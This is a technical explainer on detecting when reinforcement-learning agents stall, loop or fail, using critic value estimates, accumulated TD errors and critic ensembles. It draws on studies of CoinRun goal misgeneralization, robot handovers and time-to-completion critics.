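| What happens next | Value estimate | TD errors | Discounted sum over the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the goal on schedule | Rises to 10 | About 0 at every step | 0 |
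| The agent circles and the estimate does not react | Stays at 6.7 | −0.067 at every step | Approaches −5.5 |
| The agent circles and the estimate collapses | Falls to 0 in one step | −6.7 once, then 0 | −5.5 |
| The agent makes ten more steps of progress and dies | Rises to 7.4, then the episode ends | −7.4 once, at the end | −5.5 |

In any complete episode without reward, the prediction errors sum to minus the first prediction. All three failures therefore have the same total, and the evaluator learns nothing from it beyond the score. The failures differ in when the shortfall arises. A death produces one large error at the end, too late for a warning. An unnoticed stall produces a long run of small negative errors, and a collapse produces a burst of negative errors followed by errors near zero.

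Once the value estimate has fallen to zero, an agent that keeps wandering produces TD errors of zero, just as it would if everything were going to plan. A stall at a low value is also hard to detect because the error is small, only −0.005 per step at $v = 0.5$. An evaluator therefore needs the level of the estimate as well as the accumulated error.

Slow progress produces a weaker version of the same pattern. If an agent takes two steps to make the progress it made in one step during training, its value estimate rises about half as fast as it should. At a value of 8, the shortfall is about 0.04 per step. An alarm on the accumulated error would eventually go off for this agent too, even though it is heading for the goal. The alarm could also go off for a CoinRun agent that has run past the coin and is standing at the far wall, if the critic learned to associate the wall with reward.

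These numbers follow from the definitions and an idealised critic. In a new environment the critic is not accurate, its errors need not average zero, and even a successful agent may show a steady drift. The threshold should therefore be set from recorded successes, preferably in similar environments. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does this with a different signal, the difference between a robot's newly planned actions and those it planned shortly before. Its method adds up these differences over the episode and raises a warning when the total exceeds a threshold set on successful runs. The totals grew faster in failed runs. The same procedure would work for TD errors.

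### How the discount factor changes the signal

The error in a stall is proportional to $1-\gamma$, so the discount factor largely determines how visible a stall is. For an agent that circles at a value of 8:

| Discount factor | TD error per step | Stalled steps needed for a total of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.08 | 50 |
| 0.995 | −0.04 | 100 |
| 0.999 | −0.008 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | Never |

At a discount factor of 0.999, the agent would have to circle for half of the longest possible CoinRun level before the errors added up to −4. The estimate also rises less as the agent approaches the goal. Between 60 and 20 steps from the goal, an accurate estimate rises from 5.5 to 8.2 at 0.99, but only from 9.4 to 9.8 at 0.999. With the usual noise, steady progress would look almost the same as a plateau on a chart.

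Designers choose a high discount factor because a lower one makes distant rewards nearly worthless during training. An evaluator who wants a clearer signal could train a second critic with a lower discount factor on the same policy's episodes, without changing the policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away contributes less than 1 per cent of its size to the estimate, so this critic would detect stalls only in the later part of a long task.

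A collapse is less sensitive to the discount factor. If a character falls into a pit and can never reach the coin, the correct value drops to zero whatever the discount factor, and the TD error is about as large as the estimate was before the fall.

### Trend and surprise in the IxDRL toolkit

*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a software toolkit that computes measures like these to help people understand what a trained agent can and cannot do. Three of its measures use the value estimate. The first, Value, is the estimate rescaled so that the lowest estimate across all recorded episodes is −1 and the highest is 1.

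The second, *Goal Conduciveness*, is the trend of the estimate. If $g_t$ is the slope per step of the estimate, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the measure is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \frac{100\,g_t}{\sqrt{1 + (100\,g_t)^2}}.$$

The formula maps any slope to a score between −1 and 1. The toolkit calculates the slope from the three latest value estimates. In the example with a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a scale from 0 to 10, an agent making steady progress 40 steps from the goal scores about 0.56, while an agent on a plateau scores 0. At a discount factor of 0.999, the score for steady progress falls to about 0.1, which is close to the plateau score.

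The toolkit estimates the slope with the standard three-point formula, $\tfrac{3}{2}V_t - 2V_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}V_{t-2}$, which can produce a false rise after a sudden collapse. If the value estimate drops by a tenth of its range in one step and then stays flat, the formula gives a steep fall at that step and a rise at the next. After the squeeze, the two scores are about −1.0 and +0.98. These nearly cancel when averaged, so for detecting a collapse it is better to look at the lowest score or to compare estimates that are further apart.

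The third measure, *Incongruity*, is the one-step TD error divided by the range of rewards in the task:

$$\mathcal{I}(t) = \frac{r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

The toolkit does not add up these errors. An agent stalled at a value of 8 in a task with rewards from 0 to 10 would score −0.008 at every step, which is too small to notice on a scale from −1 to 1.

Sequeira and Gervasio recorded 1,000 episodes each from three agents: one playing Breakout, one controlling a simulated hopping robot and one commanding units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity both averaged close to zero for all three agents, although their competence differed a lot. The hopping robot did very well, while the StarCraft agent achieved its main objective in 36 per cent of episodes, lost in 25 per cent and ran out of time in the rest. Sequeira, Hostetler and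 Gervasio (2022) had already applied the same formulas to the StarCraft task in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the low average Incongruity to the absence of random rewards. Based on the derivation above, a more general reason may be that a reasonably accurate critic's errors average about zero in any task. The average slope is also uninformative in a long episode, because it equals the difference between the last and first estimates divided by the number of steps. These measures may well be informative at particular moments, but averaging over whole episodes hides that information. In StarCraft, Incongruity was high when the agent gained powerful aircraft or the enemy received reinforcements, which are surprises but not signs that the agent has lost direction.

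The Breakout agent provides a real example of a loop. It often destroyed most of the bricks and then kept bouncing the ball through empty space without hitting the rest. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test whether accumulated TD errors reveal this stall, though it would be a good test case. They grouped the episodes by average scores on six measures, without using points or lives. The group with the lowest average Value contained 190 episodes from late in the game, when few bricks remained and the agent went on to lose its last lives. This does not show that the critic's estimates reflected the agent's difficulties, because they should also be low when few bricks are left to earn points from.

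The scaling also makes comparisons between agents unreliable. The hopping robot had the highest average Value, which Sequeira and Gervasio link to its good performance. But if each agent's scale runs from its lowest estimate to its highest, a high average means only that most of the robot's estimates were near the top of its range. To use Value during an episode, the operator would also have to fix the scale in advance, because the highest and lowest estimates are not known until all episodes are over.

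### Sudden jumps from misread images

A sharp fall in the estimate can come from the critic alone. In one study, researchers trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about 1 in 200 levels. They then searched its play for mistakes. The discount factor was 0.999 and the coin was the only reward, so they could read the value estimate as the probability of success, slightly reduced for the time needed to succeed.

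They filtered the recordings by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced and that PPO commonly uses to compute advantages. In full, its weighted sum of TD errors is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l},$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights decline. At $\lambda = 0$ only the present error counts. At $\lambda = 1$ the result is the discounted sum from earlier. The researchers used the training value of 0.95, at which an error 20 steps later has about a third of the weight of the present one. An unusually high or low result means that something unexpected happened or that the estimate was wrong to begin with.

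The search found two clear misreadings, each lasting a single step, which was too short to affect what the agent did. In one, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the character, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw.

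An evaluator looking at errors one at a time could mistake the second case for the start of a collapse. The drop produces a TD error of about −0.091, which is nearly cancelled by an error of about +0.089 when the estimate recovers to 94 per cent at the next step. A permanent stall at 94 per cent produces an error of only −0.00094 per step, but these errors add up to −0.094 after 100 steps.

GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ would rank the two cases in the wrong order for detecting loss of direction. The formula gives the misread step a score of about +0.089, because the outcome is better than the misread estimate, but gives a step in a permanent stall only about −0.018. The filter works well for finding errors in the critic, which is what the researchers wanted. A longer sum would be better for finding stalls, and it would also ignore brief misreadings.

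The study also shows that a quick death can come with little warning. In one failed level, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far to the right in mid-air and could no longer avoid the saw when it reappeared. While the saw was hidden, neither the policy nor the critic had any information about it, so no signal based on the current image could have given a warning.

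### Low values in unfamiliar states

The misread images came from an agent playing the kind of levels it had trained on. Testing whether low values predict failure in unfamiliar situations requires many such situations and a record of which ones the agent handles. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) created unfamiliar situations by having one agent take over from another.

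Researchers trained agents with several algorithms to control simulated walking and hopping robots. They then let one agent (the "stranger") control a robot for a while before handing it over to another agent in mid-stride. They took the handover points only from the stranger's best runs, so they knew that the robot could continue from there. A test agent passed if it kept going for a set number of steps without the simulator ending the episode, which normally happens when the robot falls over. The physics and the task stayed the same, and only the robot's posture and movement at the handover were new.

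Many agents failed after taking over from another agent. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary runs but in 81.6 per cent of handovers from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own way, with a fixed upper-body posture, and had to return to that posture before it could continue.

Lan and colleagues then checked whether the agents' value estimates were lower where they went on to fail. They used agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method whose critic outputs a *Q-value*, the predicted return after taking a particular action in a given state. The Q-value of the action that the policy chooses can serve as a value estimate. These are the averages for handovers from other SAC agents:

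| Robot | Handovers where the agent fails | Handovers where the agent succeeds | The agent's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 103 | 305 | 590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 298 | 394 | 522 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 337 | 355 | 363 |

Average Q-values were lower where the agent failed, for all three robots and for strangers trained with any of the four algorithms. But they were also much too low where it succeeded, at least for the humanoid. In the successful handovers, the test agent collected about 2,733 points in 500 steps, nearly as many as the stranger. At about 5.5 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is about 550. The average Q-value was 305, probably little more than half the correct value.

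An operator who stopped the humanoid whenever the Q-value was far below its usual 590 would interrupt many runs that were about to succeed. A better threshold is difficult to choose because the averages depend on where the unfamiliar states come from. The test agent's average Q-value was 140 when it succeeded after handovers from SA-PPO agents, but 145 when it failed after handovers from TD3 agents.

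Lan and colleagues do not report an AUROC, but the averages and spreads they give imply a rough one if the spreads describe variation between states and the values are roughly normally distributed. For the humanoid, the Q-value would then separate failed from successful handovers with an AUROC of about 0.81, and successful handovers from the agent's own states with an AUROC of about 0.94. For Walker2d, the figures would be about 0.71 and 0.83. In both cases, a low Q-value seems to be a better sign of an unfamiliar state than of coming failure. For the hopper, both figures would be about 0.6, so the Q-value would be little use for either purpose.

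A second experiment supports the view that low Q-values carry some useful information. Lan and colleagues retrained SAC agents by sometimes starting them from states they had visited earlier in training. When the starting states were picked at random, the humanoid's failure rate after handovers from other SAC agents fell from 38.0 per cent to 19.7 per cent. It fell to 5.8 per cent when the researchers instead drew five candidates each time and picked the one with the lowest Q-value. For the hopper, whose Q-values hardly differed between states, the number of candidates made little difference.

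The experiment measured the value estimate once, before the outcome was clear, and did not follow it through the episode, where the TD errors could correct a pessimistic start. If the estimate is too low and the agent recovers its balance, the estimate should rise back to normal and produce positive TD errors. Low values would therefore be more worrying without positive errors, which would indicate that the agent is doing better than predicted. The failures were mostly falls, which resemble quick deaths in CoinRun more than wandering or looping. A critic that gives low values to unstable postures may not do the same for a robot that walks steadily in circles.

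### Robots that predict the time to completion

Some recent robot systems have critics that predict how long the task will take. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A large network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a separate, smaller network acts as the critic.

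The robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until the episode ends, then 0 if it succeeds or a large penalty if it fails. Rewards are not discounted, so when success is certain, the value is minus the number of steps remaining. Amin and colleagues rescale this value to between −1 and 0 using the longest episode for each task.

During a stall, the TD error is $r - (1-\gamma)v$. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 1, the second term disappears and the error is −1 at every step, however far the robot is from finishing. The errors over a 50-step stall add up to −50. With a single discounted reward at the goal, the signal is weak early in a task, when the value is still low.

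To train the robot, Amin and colleagues calculate advantages over 50 steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o$ is the robot's observation. This is the sum of 50 TD errors without discounting. In steps rather than rescaled units, suppose a robot starts with an estimate of −600. If it works at the predicted speed, the estimate is −550 after 50 steps and the advantage is 0. If it fumbles with a sleeve for 50 steps and gets nowhere, the advantage is −50. If it drops the shirt and the estimate falls to −800, the advantage is −250. The training procedure marks each action as good or bad according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, so a long stall would tend to count as bad.

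The published charts show the estimate dropping at visible mistakes and rising during fast progress, in one successful shirt-folding episode, one failed manipulation task and five other tasks. In some stretches it swings up and down. These examples are encouraging, but Amin and colleagues chose them for illustration and do not report how often the estimate drops without a mistake or how many mistakes it misses. The training results offer indirect evidence that the estimates track progress. The full method, which uses advantages computed from the estimates as well as human corrections, more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for varied laundry and espresso and roughly halved the failure rate, which would be hard to explain if the estimates were unrelated to progress. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures occurred because the robot ran out of time, which a time-to-completion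 estimate should help detect.

This critic first learns from human demonstrations, so it estimates how long a person controlling the robot would need. A robot that works more slowly than a person would therefore produce negative errors throughout a good episode. Later rounds of training add the robot's own attempts, and the estimate becomes a blend of the person's time and the robot's. The errors average zero only for the policy that the critic describes, so here too an operator should set the alarm threshold from the robot's own successful episodes.

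With a penalty for failure, a low value can again mean either danger or delay. If a robot has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in 200 steps and a 20 per cent chance of failing with a total penalty of 2,000, its value is −560, the same as for a robot that is certain to finish in 560 steps. The critic in *π∗0.6* could separate these cases because it outputs a probability for each of 201 possible values before taking the average. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example of how the full distribution can help, using a model that also predicts the number of steps to success. When the robot made an error it had to recover from, the prediction spread into several peaks for faster and slower recoveries, then narrowed to a single peak as the robot recovered. This spread is different from disagreement among several critics, because it comes from one network and describes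 the range of outcomes that network predicts.

### Agents without a critic

None of these signals exists for an agent that has no critic. An agent that learned only by imitating demonstrations has none unless its developers trained one separately. The same is true of language models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for teaching them to reason and use tools. PPO needs a critic to judge whether an outcome was better than usual. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. In its basic form, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

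$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times, succeeds twice and gets a reward of 1 for each success. The two successful attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the six others about −0.6. Every step of a failed attempt gets the same −0.6, including any sensible steps before the model went wrong. Training never requires a prediction of how well an unfinished attempt is going, so afterwards there is no value estimate to collapse and no TD error to add up.

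An evaluator can still train a critic for such an agent after the agent has been trained, without changing the agent. The evaluator records many episodes, notes how much reward followed each step, and trains a network to predict that amount from the observation. Amin and colleagues train their critic in essentially this way, on the final outcomes of recorded episodes. The resulting estimate is an outside prediction of the agent's success rather than a reading from its own networks. It can have an advantage over an original critic, because the evaluator can include many episodes in which the agent got lost, so that the critic learns to give low values to situations that rarely came up while the agent was learning.

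## Why a critic can stay confident while the agent goes wrong

The critic inside an actor-critic agent learns from the same episodes as the policy, so episodes that leave the goal ambiguous also leave the correct value ambiguous. An evaluator who trains a separate critic can choose that critic's training episodes.

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin always lies beside the end wall. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which found the misread coin and buzzsaw, uses a toy calculation to show how this affects a critic. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could produce this rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall, or by ignoring the coin and adding 2 for the wall.

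| Critic | Coin and wall together (training) | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Mostly coin | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Wall only | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three critics are equally accurate in training. In a level where the agent runs past the coin and reaches the bare wall, the "mostly coin" critic's estimate falls at the end, while the "wall only" critic's estimate rises. A critic's estimate is therefore evidence about the cues it learned, and only indirectly about the designer's intended goal.

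Actor and critic often share layers as well, and then they miss the same things. In Hilton and colleagues' network, one stack of layers feeds nine action outputs and one value output. The researchers edited the weights so that the later layers no longer received the main signal for buzzsaws. The agent then lost 12.76 per cent of 10,000 test levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. They did not report the edited network's value estimates, but the value output depends on the same edited layer, so the critic must have lost that signal too. Its estimate would probably stay high even as the agent ran into many saws.

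### The coin and the end wall

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first described the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The paper's final version (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) adds two tests of the critic.

One test used 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

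In the test levels, an accurate critic's estimate would drop to zero once the agent passed the coin, because this agent doesn't turn back for it. The learned estimate instead rises as the agent nears the wall, as it would in a successful episode. An alarm based on value collapse would therefore probably not go off during the run. That is the right result if the alarm is only meant to detect loss of direction, since the agent is still heading for the wall, but as a general failure alarm it would miss the failure these levels were designed to produce.

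The test can't rule out a small effect of the coin, because estimates vary between images for many other reasons. Erasing only the coin from an image would be a more sensitive test. Langosco and colleagues also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps are hard to interpret, because even a buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the estimate.

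In other tasks, an evaluator could test whether the critic is predicting a substitute reward, such as the 1 point that Abdel Sadek and colleagues awarded when the mouse first reached the corner. The evaluator would add up the discounted substitute reward that follows each step and check whether the value estimates track this sum better than they track the true reward.

### An agent that walks through the wall

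The actor and the critic can also learn different wrong goals. In their other test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the policy led the agent to the states that the critic rated highest, the agent would stop at the wall or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through every time. In the typical episode they plotted, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right.

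Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as "move right" and the critic's as "move to the wall". There were no exceptions in 114 cases, so the true rate of exceptions for this agent is probably below 3 per cent, although agents from other training runs might behave differently.

The actor and the critic can be mismatched because the trained policy picks its actions without using the critic. During training, moving right led towards both the wall and the coin, so pursuing either goal required nearly the same actions. No training episode continued beyond the wall, so the agent had no experience there that could have corrected this mismatch.

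The agent's path is as direct as before, even though the critic's falling estimate suggests that the agent has passed its best moment and things are getting worse. A falling estimate during competent movement therefore indicates conflict between the actor and the critic, not aimlessness. A detector of lost agents that relied on the estimate alone would raise a false alarm.

The critic's value estimate could still be useful if the critic had learned to value the coin while the actor had learned to run right. The estimate would then fall as the agent passed the coin, correctly signaling goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

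The area beyond the wall looks unlike anything in training, so the estimate might fall there simply because the critic extrapolates badly. The comparison of 950 images supports a learned link between the end of the level and high value, but it doesn't explain what happens past the wall. Adding a second wall further to the right would help separate the explanations. If the estimate rose again as the agent approached it, the wall itself would be the likely cue.

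The policy's confidence may also differ from the critic's. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, a similar agent's action probabilities triggered requests for help most often at the far wall, where Langosco and colleagues' critic gave its highest estimates.

### Do CoinRun critics respond to the coin?

Earlier evidence suggested that a CoinRun critic does use the coin. Hilton and colleagues traced the value estimate back to a middle layer of their network using *attribution*, which splits the estimate into contributions from the parts of a layer. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and what the network would give if every unit in the layer were at zero. They then grouped the layer's units into a few features, one of which responded strongly to coins, and found that coins usually contributed positively to the estimate.

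The background shape that the network mistook for a coin supports the same conclusion, since it raised the value estimate, but it was next to a wall. Coins and end walls always appear together in training, so we can't tell from that increase how the critic would respond to one without the other. Hilton and colleagues confirmed their buzzsaw and enemy features by editing the network and counting the resulting failures, but they made no such edit for the coin.

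jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same tools to levels with randomly placed coins. (jbkjr is the username of Jack Koch.) The coin generally no longer made a positive contribution. Coins now appeared in several features, some of which also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive". In a plot of the estimate over one whole episode, a reaction to the coin was plausible but not certain, while the reaction to the approaching wall was far stronger. jbkjr and Langosco also ran the network that Hilton and colleagues had published and found that it too ran past the coin.

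Jacob Hilton replied in the comments. He had no doubt that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the analysis of the critic:

- **Game version.** His network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version. The original shows the character's speed as two grey squares in the top left of the image and the Procgen version does not, so the test images were less familiar than the post's authors may have realised.
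- **Choice of features.** The post used the modified levels both to pick out the important features and to measure their contributions. A coin feature could still contribute in these levels but too weakly to be picked. Hilton suggested choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring them in the modified ones.
- **Source of the change.** If the coin contributes less, the early layers may be detecting it less well, or the later layers may be giving it less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.
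- **Extreme examples.** Researchers label a feature by looking at the images that excite it most. These images may be full of coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

The difference between game versions matters because the coin feature in Hilton's network also responded strongly to the speed display when the character was running right at full speed. Without the display, the feature could behave differently even if the coin were in its usual place.

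Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether jbkjr and Langosco had plotted the estimate for more than one episode. They did not reply to either comment in the thread. The closest answer is the comparison of 950 images in the later paper. It uses the value output directly, so it avoids the problems of choosing and labelling features, and it doesn't depend on a single episode. The agents in that paper trained on the Procgen version, which removes the mismatch between games. But the comparison doesn't show what happens inside Hilton's network, or where in a network the information about the coin gets lost.

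*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization* offers later evidence from another PPO agent. A second network was trained to choose at each step between this agent's action and an expert's. Given the game image, it chose the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given only the agent's internal representation of the image, it chose the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges. The paper suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

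That conclusion is probably too strong. Coins in these levels often lie on ledges, so asking for help near ledges works well enough without any information about coins. The second network may have learned only this strategy even if some information about the coin was available to it. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the agent's internal state would be a more direct test.

These findings may not conflict. A middle layer can detect coins even if later layers don't use that information. The networks may also differ, since Hilton's trained for about 2 billion steps on the original game and Langosco and colleagues' trained for 200 million on the Procgen version. As the toy calculation shows, accuracy in training doesn't determine how a critic divides its weight between the coin and the wall, so an operator who monitors the value output would have to test the particular critic in use.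 The evidence clearly suggests that the critic in the 2022 paper relies more on the wall than on the coin.

### Going round in circles without memory

Even a critic that has learned the right goal can miss a loop if it has no memory, because the tenth visit to a spot looks the same as the first.

A critic that cannot see some important difference learns an average over it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, write this average as

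$$\bar{V}(s) = \sum_z q_z(s)\, V_z(s),$$

where $s$ is what the critic sees, $z$ is the hidden condition, $V_z(s)$ is the correct value under that condition and $q_z(s)$ is how often the condition holds when the critic sees $s$. They apply it to hidden differences between training environments, but whether the agent is stuck can also be a hidden condition.

Imagine a spot that looks the same in two kinds of level. In 95 per cent of levels, the agent has an even chance of moving on each time it reaches the spot, and otherwise circles back. The correct value there is 8. The other 5 per cent are traps, in which the agent circles until time runs out after 50 visits, and the correct value is 0. A critic that remembers earlier visits can work out that a trap is increasingly likely:

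| Times the agent has come back | Probability of a trap | Ideal estimate with memory | Estimate without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 63% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The estimate without memory is low because the agent visits the spot 50 times in each trap but only twice on average in an ordinary level, so traps supply 57 per cent of the training examples from this spot. The estimate is wrong in both kinds of level. On the first visit in an ordinary level, it is less than half of what it should be, which could set off a false alarm. On the fiftieth visit in a trap, it still hasn't fallen any further. If training contained no traps, the critic would output 8 on every visit, and the size of its estimate would give the operator no warning.

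In CoinRun, enemies move and the image is rarely identical twice, so the estimate would vary slightly from one visit to the next. But the number of visits can't itself lower the estimate.

Averaging over hidden differences seems to affect how well agents perform. Liu and colleagues told the critic, but not the actor, which training environment each observation came from. Across the 16 Procgen games, one version of this change raised the agents' combined score on unseen levels by 40.8 per cent. The experiment did not test how well the agents' value estimates warned of failure. The change also does not directly help an operator, because a new environment has no label that the critic has learned to interpret.

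Some critics have memory. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the actor and critic receive the state of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. A critic like this could lower its estimate each time the agent returns to the same place. But it would have to learn this from episodes in which the agent got stuck, and a successful agent rarely gets stuck late in training. If the critic has no memory, the operator can count revisits or accumulate TD errors instead.

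### Wrong in either direction

The design of a neural network doesn't guarantee that a critic will give low estimates for unfamiliar images, although the humanoid's critic tended to do so after handovers. Training adjusts the critic's output only on the images that come up in training, and its output for other images is a side effect of those adjustments.

Hilton and colleagues' attribution method gives some idea of a CoinRun critic's output when no familiar features are present. With every unit in the middle layer set to zero, the critic's value estimate was of the same order as its average estimate, which is high because the agent usually succeeds. An unfamiliar scene that activates few of the network's features might therefore still get a fairly confident estimate, which would not reveal that the agent was wandering.

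The estimate can also be too low. The misread buzzsaw lowered it for only one step, but in a new environment, a misleading shape might be part of the scenery. The estimate would then stay low for as long as the shape was in view, and an agent making good progress would appear to be in trouble. Neither averaging over a few steps nor adding up TD errors would remove this false alarm.

Familiar objects can cause the same problem when they appear in unfamiliar places. Hilton and colleagues note that coins never appear in the left half of the image in ordinary CoinRun, because the character is always in the centre and the coin is always ahead. Once an agent runs past a misplaced coin, the coin appears on the left. The critic was never trained on such images, so its value estimate could rise or fall.

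The actor and the critic may also misinterpret the same input. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where it collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. The actor and critic share their image-processing layers, so if one treats the displayed keys as collectable, the other may well do the same. The critic's value estimate could then stay high for the rest of the episode while the agent appeared stuck, though Langosco and colleagues did not report that estimate.

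Moving the alarm threshold cannot correct for both overestimates and underestimates. A higher threshold catches more lost agents whose estimates are too high, but it also flags more competent agents whose estimates are too low. Before relying on the estimate in a new environment, an operator could run trial episodes there and compare each estimate with the discounted reward that followed. In the CoinRun test levels, this check would quickly expose the problem, because the estimate is highest next to a wall where there is no reward.

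## Disagreement among several critics

A single critic can give a wrong estimate with no sign of the error in its output. An evaluator who trains several critics for the same task can compare their estimates and treat disagreement as a sign of missing training experience. How useful this comparison is depends on what makes the critics differ.

### How critics come to differ

Two critics with the same initial weights, the same data and the same training procedure would end up identical, so designers have to build in some variation.

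The simplest way to make the critics differ is to start each one from its own random weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and critics that reach different settings can extrapolate differently.

Critics can also learn from different data. In 2016, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed an efficient way to do this, originally to help agents explore. A single network splits at the end into several output layers, or *heads*, and each head acts as a critic. The algorithm randomly chooses which heads train on each step of experience. If each head trains on a step with probability 0.7, any two heads share about 70 per cent of their data. At 0.2, they share only about 20 per cent, but with ten heads, about 11 per cent of the experience goes unused. At 1, all the heads train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights.

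In 2018, Osband and colleagues added *randomized prior functions*. Each head $f_k$ gets a partner network $p_k$ with random weights that never change, and the critic's output is the sum:

$$V_k(s) = f_k(s) + p_k(s).$$

Suppose the correct value of a familiar state is 8, and the fixed networks of two critics output +2 and −1 there. Training teaches the heads to output 6 and 9, so both sums are 8. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed networks might output −3 and +4. The heads haven't been trained to offset these numbers, so if they still output 6 and 9, the critics disagree sharply, at 3 and 13. Without the fixed networks, the initial weights have to be both the starting point for training and the source of differences between critics outside the data.

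The last choice is whether the critics share a *target*, the value each learns to match, which is usually the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose state A leads to a rarely visited state B, where three critics output 10, 6 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward, critics with separate targets learn values of 9.9, 5.9 and 2.0 for A, so their disagreement about B spreads back to A. If they share a target that uses the lowest estimate, they all learn 2.0 for A and the disagreement there disappears. With a shared target, disagreement therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about the present state rather than about the states that follow.

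### Measuring the spread

For $N$ critics with outputs $V_1, \dots, V_N$, the usual measure is the variance around their mean, or its square root, the standard deviation:

$$\sigma^2(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(V_i(s) - \bar V(s)\big)^2, \qquad \bar V(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(s).$$

Suppose five critics output 8.1, 8.3, 7.9, 8.2 and 8.0 in one state. Their mean is 8.1 and their standard deviation is 0.14. In another state they output 8.1, 3.0, 6.5, 1.2 and 7.2, with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 2.64. An operator who saw only the first critic's output would see 8.1 in both states.

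With so few critics, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the outputs are normally distributed, random differences between trained critics typically make it vary by about a third of its size with five critics and about a quarter with ten, so a small rise is weak evidence of a real change.

The spread also depends on the size of the values. If each critic is off by a few per cent, the critics will differ more near the goal, where values are high, than far from it. The alarm threshold for the spread, like the one for the value estimate, should therefore come from successful episodes at the same stage.

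### Tests on unfamiliar states

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct early test. Its agent moved through a 12-by-4 grid with a wall in the middle. In training, the agent always started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half. For the test, the researchers swapped the two halves. The agent used Q-learning, which has no separate policy network. Its network predicts the return of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The researchers could therefore measure uncertainty in the same network that chose the moves.

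They compared ensembles of ten heads, with and without randomized priors, against two versions of *dropout*, which switches off random units in a single network. Running the same input many times with different units off gives a range of outputs, which can stand in for the estimates of several critics. In one version, concrete dropout, the network learns how often to switch units off in each layer.

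Over 10,000 training episodes, disagreement among the heads fell in the training grid and was always higher in the mirrored one. The priors widened this gap. With dropout, the reported uncertainty sometimes grew during training and at some points was higher in the training grid than in the mirrored one, so an operator could not have relied on it.

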